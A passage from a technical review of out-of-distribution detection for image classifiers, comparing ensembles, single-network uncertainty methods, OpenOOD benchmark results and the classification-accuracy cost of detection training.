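Energy lost its advantage on the related ImageNet classes, where mean entropy had an AUROC of 79.8% and mean energy 77.6%. Going from one network to five raised the AUROC of both scores on those classes by about 1.6 points. The ensemble was also more accurate on the known classes, at 83.7% compared with 81.0% for an average member.

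### Whether one larger network would do

If an ensemble helps mainly by making better predictions, a larger network might help in the same way. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their "OOD" images are new or altered images of the known classes, such as newly collected photographs or blurred copies, so the experiments concern covariate shift, not new classes.

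They measure disagreement by the variance of the members' probabilities, added up over the classes. For the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the variance is 0.16 for each class, or 0.32 in total. This number has a precise link to the Brier score, which is the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer (lower is better):

$$\text{mean Brier score of the members} - \text{Brier score of the ensemble} = \text{variance}$$

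If the first class is correct, the two members have Brier scores of 0.02 and 1.62, for an average of 0.82. The mean prediction (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.50, so the difference is again 0.32. The variance therefore equals the amount by which averaging the predictions lowers the Brier score, whether or not the image is unfamiliar.

Abe and colleagues tested 13 ensembles of five networks each and found that predictions varied more between members on shifted images than on ordinary ones. But the individual members were also less sure about the shifted images. Among images on which the members were equally unsure, the difference in variance almost disappeared. Xia and Bouganis found the same pattern for new classes, which makes the finding more relevant to OOD detection.

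Abe and colleagues then compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one larger network, a WideResNet. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer sample of the same ten classes. They also tended to improve on the same images, and their gains had a correlation of 0.81 across the CIFAR-10 test images and 0.76 across the CIFAR-10.1 images.

In a further test, ensembles did not lose less accuracy on shifted images than single networks did. A single network's accuracy on shifted images can be predicted closely from its accuracy on ordinary ones, and nearly the same linear relationship held for ensembles. Mixing different architectures in one ensemble made no difference.

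Abe and colleagues conclude that, apart from practical considerations, they know of no reason to prefer an ensemble over a well-chosen larger network. Those considerations can be substantial, and they acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always easy. Their work is good evidence that disagreement between members adds little to the members' own uncertainty. However, they did not test whether the larger network is as good at recognising new classes, so the work is only indirect evidence that one large network could replace an ensemble as an OOD detector.

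Later experiments also gave mixed results. Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, trained five networks on satellite images. Strongly blurring the images raised mutual information from 0.023 to 0.288, so the networks clearly disagreed more under the shift. The entropy of the mean prediction rose from 0.076 to 0.752. Subtracting the mutual information from this entropy gives the members' mean entropy, which rose from about 0.05 to 0.46, so a single network would also have given a strong warning.

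In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis and Spadon used ten small convolutional networks trained on five CIFAR-10 classes. On the other five classes, mutual information had an AUROC of 66.6%, compared with 62.3% for the MSP of one network. On house numbers from SVHN, mutual information did worse than the single network's MSP, with 67.2% against 72.3%. One would expect the opposite if the networks disagreed more on images further from the training data. The networks were only 81% accurate, so the result may not hold for more accurate ones.

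### Several predictions from one network

Several methods are designed to provide an ensemble's benefits without training and running several full networks. The oldest is Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani introduced in 2016. It leaves dropout on at test time and runs the same image through the network several times. Each pass switches off different units and gives a slightly different prediction, and these predictions are treated as if they came from separate ensemble members. The method needs only one training run and one set of weights, but it requires many passes per image.

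Packed ensembles, from 2023, fit several small networks inside one. They divide the channels of each layer into groups and remove the connections between the groups, so that each group works as a separate member. For example, a simplified layer that connects 256 channels to another 256 has 65,536 weights. Doubling the width to 512 channels and dividing them into four groups of 128 gives 4 × 128², or the same 65,536 weights. The four members can then train together and give their predictions in one pass with about as much computation as the original network, but each is half as wide.

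Last-layer ensembles share even more of the network, training several final layers, or heads, on one set of features. Each head adds little computation, but because all the heads learn from the same features and labels, they tend to end up with nearly the same predictions, even when they start from different random weights.

Gillis and Spadon compared two remedies for this collapse. One pushes the weights of different heads to be perpendicular. That works poorly when each head has two layers, because the second layer can undo the differences in the first. Their preferred remedy acts on the outputs of the first layer instead. They collect these outputs for $N$ images and all the heads in a matrix $Z$, with one row per image and $Q$ columns, subtract each column's mean, and add a penalty to the classification loss:

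$$\Omega = \frac{1}{Q}\left\lVert \frac{1}{N}Z^\top Z - I \right\rVert^2$$

The penalty is zero when every column has a variance of 1 and no two columns are correlated. Two heads that compute the same thing have strongly correlated columns, so reducing the penalty makes the heads differ more.

In their July 2026 results, Gillis and Spadon used 32 heads on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The OOD datasets were those of OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 benchmark, without Places365. The table gives AUROCs, with mutual information as the score for the heads:

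| Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP of the original network | 85.9% | 90.9% |
| KNN | 88.7% | 93.4% |
| 32 ordinary heads | 81.2% | 85.8% |
| 32 heads with perpendicular weights | 84.3% | 89.2% |
| 32 heads with the penalty on outputs | 85.8% | 91.2% |

Both remedies clearly helped, but the best version only matched the original network's MSP, which requires no extra heads. KNN did better than both, although it has to store the training features. The penalty also needs tuning, since making it eight times stronger lowered the AUROCs to 76.5% and 83.3%.

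More disagreement does not always improve detection. In Gillis and Spadon's test with small networks and five known classes, the penalty raised the variance between the predictions of ten heads from 0.00005 to 0.0093, which is over 40% of the variance among ten separate networks. Yet AUROC on the other five classes was 59.1%, compared with 64.4% for heads with perpendicular weights. Feature overlap in the shared network affects every head, whereas separately trained networks may overlap on different images.

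A compromise is to use a few separate networks with several heads each. Anumasa and colleagues train the heads to classify clean images correctly and to disagree on blurred copies, which serve as a kind of synthetic outlier. They report that three networks with five heads each matched or beat five full networks on two collections of aerial images, with about 38% fewer weights and 40% fewer passes through the main part of the network. They used spiking networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses, so the reductions may differ for ordinary classifiers.

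### SNGP and DDU

Two other methods use a single prediction and try to keep unfamiliar images away from known ones in feature space. The aim is for distances between features $h$ to reflect distances between images $x$, within two limits:

$$L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert \le \lVert h-h'\rVert \le L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The lower limit stops the network from mapping very different images to the same features, and the upper limit stops small changes to an image from moving its features far. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, help enforce the lower limit. Spectral normalisation, which restricts how much each layer can stretch its input, helps enforce the upper one.

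SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) keeps the ordinary last layer and fits a Gaussian to the features of each class after training. The density of an image's features under these Gaussians indicates whether the image is familiar, while the softmax entropy indicates whether its class is ambiguous. The density score resembles Mahalanobis distance, except that each class has its own covariance matrix.

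The limits provide only weak reassurance, because distances between pixel values don't reliably reflect what an image shows. Moving a dog a few pixels to the left can change the pixel values more than replacing it with a similar-looking wolf. In Gillis and Spadon's tests on a small network, spectral normalisation with residual connections raised the far-OOD AUROC of a last-layer ensemble from 67.6% to 73.7%. But with their label-free distance score, the AUROC fell from 30.5% to 20.2%, both far below the 50% expected from guessing. They conclude that the quality of the features matters more than how evenly the network preserves distances.

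### MoDEX against five networks

Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Courtroom Analogy*, train one network to predict directly how much an ensemble's class probabilities might vary. Their method, MoDEX, builds on the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of class probabilities. It has one positive number per class, and the total of these numbers determines how tightly the distribution is concentrated. The Dirichlet distributions with numbers (9, 1) and (0.9, 0.1) both have average probabilities of 90% and 10%, but the variance, summed over the classes, is 0.016 for the first and 0.09 for the second. A network can therefore give the same prediction with different degrees of certainty.

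MoDEX, short for "mixture of Dirichlet experts", predicts one such distribution for each class. All classes share a list of numbers $\alpha$, and the distribution for class $k$ adds $\tau_k$ to the $k$-th number, which shifts the distribution toward that class. The network also predicts a weight $\omega_k$ for each distribution.

The detection score is the total variance of the class probabilities under the weighted mixture. Part of this variance comes from the spread within each distribution, and part comes from the differences between their averages. The second part is calculated much like the variance between ensemble members, but it uses values from a single pass.

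Yoon and Kim compared MoDEX with five separately trained networks on CIFAR-10, using VGG-16, an older convolutional network. They measured detection by AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, rather than AUROC, with ID images as the positives. Guessing scores about 28% on SVHN and 50% on CIFAR-100 because the test sets differ in size.

| Method | Accuracy | AUPR, SVHN | AUPR, CIFAR-100 | Time per 64 images |
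|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 90.16% | 78.40% | 85.39% | 59.9 ms |
| Five networks | 92.55% | 84.77% | 89.15% | 34.9 ms |
| MoDEX | 92.46% | 91.58% | 89.28% | 13.9 ms |

MoDEX was clearly better than the ensemble on house numbers (SVHN), but on CIFAR-100, whose classes are closer to the known ones, the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs. The ensemble of five networks was slightly better at failure detection, with an AUPR of 99.32% compared with 99.18% for MoDEX. Yoon and Kim report AUROCs for MoDEX (94.0% on SVHN and 87.5% on CIFAR-100) but not for the ensemble, so the two can only be compared on AUPR.

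The ensemble's score may also have put it at a disadvantage. Yoon and Kim detect OOD images by epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty from a model's lack of knowledge, which in an ensemble is usually measured by how much the members disagree. If they scored the five networks that way, Xia and Bouganis's results suggest that averaging the members' energies might have narrowed the gap on SVHN.

In a test using a difficult version of MNIST, with ambiguous digits and very uneven class sizes, MoDEX and DDU were practically tied at recognising clothing as unknown, with AUPRs of 98.9% and 98.8%. But MoDEX classified 69.4% of the digits correctly, compared with only 54.5% for DDU.

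### What the methods cost

The table compares costs with those of one ordinary network. "Passes" means runs through the main part of the network for each image.

| Method | Training runs | Weights and other stored values | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | 5 | 5 times | 5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten samples | 1 | Same | 10 |
| Packed ensemble | 1 | About the same, depending on width | 1 |
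| Last-layer ensemble | 1, then the heads | One network plus the heads | 1 |
| Three networks with five heads each | 3, then the heads | About 3.1 times | 3 |
| SNGP | 1 | One network plus the Gaussian process layer | 1 |
| DDU | 1, then a pass over the training data | One network plus a mean and covariance per class | 1 |
| MoDEX | 1 | About 1% more on the CIFAR datasets | 1 |

Waiting time isn't directly proportional to the number of passes. The five networks in Yoon and Kim's test took about 2.5 times as long as MoDEX. Separate networks can also run at the same time on separate processors, though this doesn't reduce the total computation or memory they need.

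Some of the lightweight methods need much more memory when there are many classes. For a ResNet-18 with 512 features and ten classes, 32 linear heads add about 164,000 weights to the network's roughly 11 million. For a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet classes, they add about 66 million, more than twice the network's own total. DDU would need 1,000 covariance matrices, while Mahalanobis distance needs only one. ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class, fewer than the 2,048 features, so none of these matrices could be inverted without further adjustment.

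## Which methods detect best when tested on the same benchmark?

Most of the results so far come from the inventors of each method, who chose their own networks, baselines and test images. Zhang and colleagues ran 40 methods under one protocol, OpenOOD, and released the results in June 2023, with the journal version following in 2024. The table gives the AUROC on each benchmark for the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the best post-hoc score, the best training method that uses no collected outliers, and outlier exposure (OE).

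| Known images | OOD images | MSP | Best post-hoc score | Best training without outliers | OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0% | 90.6% (KNN) | 92.7% (rotation prediction) | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7% | 93.5% (ViM) | 96.7% (LogitNorm) | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3% | 81.1% (maximum logit) | 80.9% (VOS) | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8% | 82.9% (relative Mahalanobis) | 88.4% (rotation prediction) | 81.4% |
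| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.3% | 83.7% (temperature scaling) | 82.7% (LogitNorm) | 84.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.1% | 93.9% (ASH) | 94.5% (NPOS) | 89.0% |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 76.0% | 78.2% (ASH) | 76.5% (rotation prediction) | Not tested |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 85.2% | 95.7% (ASH) | 92.2% (CIDER) | Not tested |

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant before computing the MSP. VOS and NPOS have no ImageNet-1K results because Zhang and colleagues did not have enough computing power to train them on that dataset.

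OE has the highest near-OOD AUROC on all three benchmarks where it was tested. It never has the highest far-OOD AUROC, and on ImageNet-200 its far-OOD AUROC is lower than MSP's. Special training methods that use no outliers work well on CIFAR, but on ImageNet-1K an ordinarily trained network with ASH beats every special training method.

### Averages for single methods

The two "best" columns are optimistic, because each cell shows whichever method happened to do best on that test. Six different post-hoc scores and five different training methods appear in the eight rows. Someone who has to choose a method before seeing any unknown images can't count on picking the winner. A crude but fairer summary is to average one method's results over all four benchmarks:

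| Method | Average near-OOD AUROC | Average far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.9% | 86.0% |
| Temperature scaling | 82.5% | 87.0% |
| KNN | 80.9% | 89.7% |
| ReAct | 81.8% | 89.2% |
| ASH | 78.5% | 87.2% |
| LogitNorm | 82.0% | 90.7% |
| Rotation prediction | 81.8% | 91.9% |

Every method here beats the MSP on far-OOD images, and rotation prediction beats it by 5.9 points. On near-OOD images, temperature scaling improves on the MSP the most, by half a point, and no other method tested on all four benchmarks has a higher near-OOD average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that near-OOD detection has improved more slowly in part because researchers mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD datasets.

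These results are from 2023 and leave out some later methods. One of these, SCALE, does better than the MSP on SSB-hard, the larger of ImageNet's two near-OOD datasets. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports AUROCs of 77.4% for SCALE and 72.1% for the MSP with a ResNet-50. The difference is smaller with a DenseNet-121, where SCALE reaches 72.8% and the MSP 71.1%.

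A detector with an AUROC around 80% still makes many errors at a strict threshold. For the MSP on CIFAR-100, Yahiaoui and colleagues list an average far-OOD FPR95 of 58.7%. By OpenOOD's definition, this means that when the MSP catches 95% of the OOD images, it also flags an average of 58.7% of the in-distribution ones.

### Why the ranking changes between benchmarks

ASH has the highest AUROC in the main results on ImageNet-1K, but on CIFAR-10 it is far worse than the MSP. The table shows how many points AUROC changes when ASH replaces the MSP:

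| Known images | Classes | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −12.8 | −12.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | −2.1 | +2.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | 200 | −1.0 | +3.8 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | +2.2 | +10.5 |

The two CIFAR benchmarks use the same architecture, image size, training schedule and far-OOD datasets. They differ only in the known images and their classes, yet ASH goes from a large loss on one to a gain on the other. The number of classes is therefore a likely reason, although nobody seems to have shown why it should matter so much to ASH. Part of the explanation is that the MSP performs worse when many classes look alike. On far-OOD images, even the plain energy score is 4.2 points better than the MSP on ImageNet-1K, but only 0.5 points better on CIFAR-10.

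On CIFAR-100, rotation prediction beats the best post-hoc score by 5.5 points on far-OOD images but is 3.8 points worse than the MSP on near-OOD images. The near-OOD result fits the method's known weakness with unknown objects that stand upright like the known ones, but that weakness does not explain why the method does well on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10. The rotation task may help there because a network can learn to separate only ten classes without learning varied features.

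LogitNorm's far-OOD average depends heavily on one dataset. *RankOOD* (2025), which introduces a newer training method, lists the CIFAR-100 results for each dataset. Compared with the MSP of an ordinary network, LogitNorm raised the AUROC on MNIST digits from 76.1% to 90.7%. It lowered the AUROC from 77.3% to 72.4% on Textures and from 78.5% to 74.6% on CIFAR-10 images.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that special training needs larger networks or more time on ImageNet. On ImageNet-1K, they used networks from each method's inventors where possible and otherwise fine-tuned an ordinary network for 30 epochs, which may be too short. But short fine-tuning doesn't fully explain the weak results, because they trained from scratch for 100 epochs on ImageNet-200, as on CIFAR. There, only NPOS beat the best post-hoc score, and only on far-OOD images.

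Some scores also did much worse than in their original papers. Mahalanobis distance had a near-OOD AUROC of 58.7% on CIFAR-100, and the version that combines several layers had 46.3%, below chance. Lee and colleagues had tuned that version on the same OOD dataset they used for testing, which OpenOOD does not allow. Relative Mahalanobis distance reached 80.2%, which supports Ren and colleagues' correction. On CIFAR-10, VOS performed about as well as the plain energy score, with 87.7% against 87.6% on near-OOD images and 90.8% against 91.2% on far-OOD images.

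### Outlier exposure at a larger scale

OE's results depend on how similar its training outliers are to the test images. For the CIFAR benchmarks, the outliers come from 597 classes absent from the OOD test sets, but the images resemble those of Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD datasets. Zhang and colleagues attribute OE's lead on CIFAR-100 to this similarity. For ImageNet-200, the outliers are photographs from the other 800 ImageNet classes. They help a little with SSB-hard and NINCO, but not with the far-OOD group of textures, plants and varied web photographs.

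Results with outlier images also depend on the training method. On CIFAR-100, OE had a near-OOD AUROC of 88.3%, while three other methods trained on the same outliers had 77.1% to 81.0%.

OE reached only 76.4% on CIFAR-10's near-OOD images in the first version of OpenOOD, compared with 94.8% in version 1.5. For the first version, Yang and colleagues used the whole Tiny ImageNet training set, which includes some known classes, and did not tune OE for it. They concluded that extra data "seems not necessary", but their OE training had probably failed, because the network was only 51.4% accurate on CIFAR-100, compared with 77.1% for the ordinary one.

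Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, tested Outlier Exposure (OE) on small and large benchmarks. They first trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and used six common OOD datasets, including SVHN, Textures and Places365. They also ran open-set tests, which split one dataset by class. On average over five training runs, OE was nearly perfect at OOD detection and was also the best method for open-set recognition.

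A later, larger benchmark tests new classes and altered images separately. The new classes come from the larger ImageNet-21K collection, while ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R supply corrupted and restyled images of known classes. Outlier Exposure (OE) performed poorly on this benchmark, but scores that depend on the length of the feature vector, especially the maximum logit, still performed well.

To find out why, Wang, Vaze and Han measured distances between images in feature space. They found that in the small tests, the outliers used for training overlapped with the OOD test images. They also found it hard to collect outliers that cover the many ways an image can differ from those in a dataset as large as ImageNet.

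Part of their larger benchmark tests whether methods flag altered images of known classes, which OE was not designed to do. OpenOOD's results on new classes alone are more favorable to OE. On near-OOD images, OE still leads the best post-hoc score by 1.2 points on ImageNet-200, down from 7.3 points on CIFAR-100. The maximum logit's advantage over the MSP is also smaller in OpenOOD, with an AUROC of 76.5% against 76.0% on ImageNet-1K's near-OOD images.

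### Deep ensembles

The version 1.5 table contains no deep ensemble. Its "MDSEns" entry looks like one, but it is the Mahalanobis score that combines several layers of one network. The 2022 version by Yang and colleagues does include deep ensembles:

| Method, 2022 version | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9% | 89.6% | 80.1% | 77.6% |
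| KNN | 90.5% | 92.8% | 79.9% | 82.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 87.3% | 90.4% | 80.1% | 79.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.6% | 93.2% | 82.7% | 80.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble was 3.7 points better than the MSP of one network on near-OOD images, but KNN gained almost as much with a single network. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble had the highest near-OOD AUROC of all the methods in that version. It also had the highest average on the four open set tests, 86.1%, compared with 85.5% for KNN and 83.9% for the MSP. The ensemble may therefore be most useful for unknown classes that resemble the known ones, where post-hoc scores have improved detection least.

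These figures can't be compared directly with the version 1.5 results. Yang and colleagues trained each method only once, and their far-OOD group for CIFAR included Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) instead of SVHN (house numbers). The near-OOD datasets were nearly the same, yet MSP scored 86.9% on CIFAR-10 in the 2022 version and 88.0% in version 1.5, so a one-point difference between the versions means little. The 2022 version has no ensemble results for ImageNet.

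### Data augmentation

Data augmentation alters the training images at random but keeps their labels. Researchers developed it for better classification, and it can also improve detection. AugMix, for example, blends several randomly distorted copies of an image. These are its AUROCs on ImageNet-1K:

| Training images | MSP, near | ASH, near | MSP, far | ASH, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 78.2% | 85.2% | 95.7% |
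| AugMix | 77.5% | 82.2% | 86.7% | 96.1% |

On near-OOD images, switching from the MSP to ASH adds 2.2 points to an ordinary network's score, and training with AugMix adds another 4. Zhang and colleagues got their best near-OOD result on ImageNet-1K with this combination. They suggest that more varied training images make the network rely less on accidental patterns, which unknown images may share with known ones.

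The gain was much smaller on ImageNet-200. None of the six augmentation methods that Zhang and colleagues tested there raised near-OOD or far-OOD AUROC by more than 1.1 points with either score. One of them, RegMixup, lowered ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 82.4% to 79.4%. The larger gain on ImageNet-1K may come partly from other differences in training, because the team used the augmentation methods' official networks where possible.

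Training recipes can also make detection worse. According to *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out of distribution Detection* (2025), torchvision's second-generation networks classify ImageNet more accurately than the first generation but have a lower AUROC, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD datasets. A detector's benchmark result may therefore not carry over to newer weights for the same architecture.

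### Full-spectrum results

On the full-spectrum benchmarks, a detector must also accept altered images of known classes. Most detectors then lose more than 10 points of AUROC on ImageNet-1K's near-OOD images:

| Score | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
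| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |

GradNorm measures how much the network's weights would have to change to make its prediction uniform. SHE compares an image's features with the typical features of its predicted class.

MOS, a training method that sorts the classes into broader groups, loses the least, with its AUROC falling from 72.9% to 66.2%. It starts below the MSP but ends above it. Augmentation with AugMix also helps here, raising SHE's near-OOD AUROC by 8.5 points to 69.7%, the best full-spectrum result, but it leaves SHE's far-OOD AUROC practically unchanged.

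Even with that combination, a random unknown image gets a less suspicious score than a random known one about 30% of the time. Some of these errors would be harmless, because the ordinary network labels only 54% of the full-spectrum ID images correctly and would have mislabeled some of the flagged ones anyway.

### Results with other networks

OpenOOD's main results all use ResNets. When Zhang and colleagues tried two transformers on ImageNet-1K, ReAct and ASH did much worse than on the ResNet, while relative Mahalanobis distance did better. The transformers were about 5 points more accurate as classifiers but had no clear advantage in detection. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because researchers designed most post-hoc scores for convolutional networks.

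In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (November 2025), Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compare VGG-13 convolutional networks trained from scratch with a fine-tuned, pre-trained ViT. Their known images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes. They also tried several training methods, including DeVries and Taylor's confidence branch.

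They grouped the OOD datasets by distance from the known images, using features from CLIP. This gave near, middle and far groups. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, for example, SVHN falls in the middle group and Places365 in the far one. They then ranked the scores within each test and used a statistical test to find which ones were indistinguishable from the best. These are the scores that stood out:

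| Task | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Finding misclassified known images | MSP, GEN | MSP, GEN |
| Near-OOD | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA |
| Middle and far OOD | fDBD, CTM, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA |

CTM is the cosine similarity between an image's features and the typical features of a known class. NNGuide adjusts the energy score using the nearest training images. Kernel PCA fits a curved surface to the training features and measures how badly that surface reproduces a new image's features.

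The ranking for the VGG-13 partly agrees with OpenOOD's CIFAR-100 results, where the maximum logit is the best post-hoc score on near-OOD images and a distance score is best on far-OOD ones. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports a similar trade-off on ImageNet, with large gains on far-OOD images, especially Textures, but consistent losses on SSB-hard. With a ResNet-50, CTM's AUROC on SSB-hard was 68.5%, compared with 72.1% for the MSP.

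GradNorm is among the best scores on the fine-tuned ViT, but on OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 its near-OOD AUROC is 54.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute such differences to how the features are arranged. On Tiny ImageNet, the VGG-13's features cluster tightly around evenly spread class means, so comparing an image with a class mean works well. The ViT's features keep more of the structure from pre-training and are less neatly arranged. Some OOD classes may also have appeared in the ViT's pre-training data, which the researchers acknowledge they did not fully check.

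### Monte Carlo dropout and the number of classes

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also report that Monte Carlo dropout, with 50 passes per image, helps more when there are more classes. They compared the best result with and without dropout in nine tests per known dataset, one on misclassified images and eight on OOD datasets. The best result was better with dropout in one test for CIFAR-10, five for CIFAR-100 and all nine for Tiny ImageNet.

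They measured this with AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. Suppose a system accepts its most confident predictions first and gradually accepts more. At each stage, the generalised risk is the share of all test images that are both accepted and wrong, and AUGRC is the average over all stages, so lower is better. In the OOD tests, every OOD image counts as wrong, and the researchers leave out known images that the network misclassifies. If $\pi$ is the share of OOD images among those that remain, then

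$$\text{AUGRC} = \pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUROC}) + \frac{\pi^2}{2}$$

For a given network and dataset, $\pi$ is fixed, so AUGRC and AUROC rank the scores identically. Between networks, $\pi$ depends on accuracy, so AUGRC can differ even when AUROC is the same. For example, with 10,000 OOD images and an AUROC of 80%, AUGRC is 0.242 if the network classifies 6,000 known images correctly and 0.237 if it classifies 6,250 correctly.

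With Tiny ImageNet as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the unknown, dropout lowered AUGRC from 0.220 to 0.216, a slightly smaller drop than in this example. Dropout averages 50 predictions, which often improves accuracy a little, so some of its apparent advantage may come from better classification rather than better detection.

### Large pre-trained networks

Zhang and colleagues also compared two networks pre-trained on much larger image collections, CLIP and DINOv2, with an ImageNet classifier of the same architecture. Without fine-tuning, CLIP was much better on far-OOD images but not clearly better on near-OOD ones. A linear classifier trained on features from DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, was better in every detection test and also more accurate.

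More recent detectors use CLIP more effectively. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) compares images with the names of the known classes and with texts that stand for everything else. With CIFAR-100 as the known dataset, it reaches an AUROC of almost 100% on MNIST digits and 84.2% on CIFAR-10 images, compared with 78.5% on CIFAR-10 for the MSP of OpenOOD's ResNet-18. With ImageNet-1K as the known dataset, it reaches 84.2% on NINCO, about 4 points more than the MSP of a ResNet-50. The comparison favours CLIP because its training images and captions probably included many of the classes that count as unknown in these tests.

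## Does better detection cost classification accuracy?

Training a network to recognise unknown images can make it worse at labelling known ones. This loss of ID accuracy is called the safety tax, though papers on OOD detection usually call it a "classification accuracy drop". Post-hoc scores don't reduce accuracy as long as the system takes its labels from the original logits, but methods that change the training might.

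### The accuracy results in OpenOOD

Researchers who develop training methods mostly report small losses in accuracy, but they chose their own networks and training times. Zhang and colleagues recorded ID accuracy alongside detection in OpenOOD, which makes the losses easier to compare. The table includes one method not yet described, ARPL, which comes from open set research. For each class, it learns a point in feature space that represents everything outside that class.

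| Training | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.25% | 86.37% | 76.18% |
| VOS | 77.20% | 86.23% | Not tested |
| MOS | 76.98% | 85.60% | 72.81% |
| Confidence branch | 76.59% | 85.92% | 75.63% |
| LogitNorm | 76.34% | 86.04% | 76.45% |
| Rotation prediction | 76.03% | 86.37% | 76.55% |
| Generalized ODIN | 74.46% | 84.56% | 74.85% |
| ARPL | 70.70% | 83.95% | 75.87% |
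| CSI | 61.60% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Outlier exposure (OE) | 76.84% | 85.82% | Not tested |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most training methods lose less than one percentage point of classification accuracy. This holds for five of the seven outlier-free methods on ImageNet-200, but on CIFAR-100 four of the eight lose more than that, and CSI loses 15.65 points.

A method's accuracy loss on one dataset poorly predicts its loss on another. MOS loses 0.27 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.37 on ImageNet-1K, while ARPL loses 6.55 on CIFAR-100 and 0.31 on ImageNet-1K. Generalized ODIN is more consistent, losing between 1.3 and 2.8 points on all three datasets.

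The effect of some methods on accuracy is unknown. CIDER and NPOS train the network without a final linear layer, and their official code does not include the exact procedure for measuring accuracy, so Zhang and colleagues left their accuracy cells empty. Each has the best far-OOD result of the outlier-free training methods on one of the ImageNet benchmarks. The table also omits IsoMax, so the evidence that it barely reduces accuracy comes from its inventors.

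### Which differences are real

Chance differences between training runs can make it look as if a detection method lowers accuracy. OE loses 0.41 points on CIFAR-100, which could easily be chance, since the standard deviation over OpenOOD's three runs was 0.10 points for ordinary training and 0.42 for OE. However, OE also loses 0.43 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on ImageNet-200, so a true loss of about half a point seems likely. Generalized ODIN's loss of 2.79 points on CIFAR-100 is far too large to be chance, since its three runs differed by only a few hundredths of a point. LogitNorm's loss of 0.91 points also looks real, with a standard deviation of 0.17.

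The ImageNet-1K results come from single networks, so the apparent gains of LogitNorm (0.27 points) and rotation prediction (0.37 points) can't be compared with the variation between training runs. With 45,000 test images, a gain of 0.27 points is about 120 more correct labels. Some of the networks were also fine-tuned for 30 epochs after ordinary training, which might raise accuracy a little whatever the loss function. A fair test would also fine-tune the ordinary network for 30 epochs with its ordinary loss. On the smaller datasets, Zhang and colleagues used each method's own settings where it had any, so part of any drop in accuracy there may also come from the training schedule.

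### What the lost accuracy buys

On CIFAR-100, the methods that lose the most classification accuracy are not the best at detection, which is evidence against a trade-off between the two. The table compares each method's far-OOD AUROC with the 77.8% that MSP reaches on an ordinary network.

| Method | Accuracy lost (points) | Change in far-OOD AUROC (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis distance, ordinary network | 0 | +5.2 |
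| VOS | 0.05 | +3.6 |
| OE | 0.41 | +3.7 |
| Confidence branch | 0.66 | −8.9 |
| LogitNorm | 0.91 | +3.8 |
| Rotation prediction | 1.22 | +10.6 |
| Generalized ODIN | 2.79 | +7.9 |
| ARPL | 6.55 | −4.1 |
| CSI | 15.65 | −11.5 |

CSI and ARPL lose the most accuracy and also detect worse than the MSP. A network that has learned poor features is likely to be bad at both tasks.

The first row matters most for deciding whether to retrain. Relative Mahalanobis distance improves far-OOD detection without reducing accuracy, and among the training methods only rotation prediction and Generalized ODIN improve it more. LogitNorm lowers accuracy by 0.91 points and yields a smaller gain in detection. OE's loss of accuracy is justified mainly on near-OOD images, where it raises the MSP's AUROC by 8 points.

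Some changes to training improve both detection and accuracy. On ImageNet-1K, AugMix raised accuracy from 76.18% to 77.63% and also raised near-OOD AUROC with both MSP and ASH. StyleAugment, which repaints training images in other styles, lowered accuracy to 74.68% and left ASH's near-OOD AUROC almost unchanged.

### Weighing wrong labels against missed outliers

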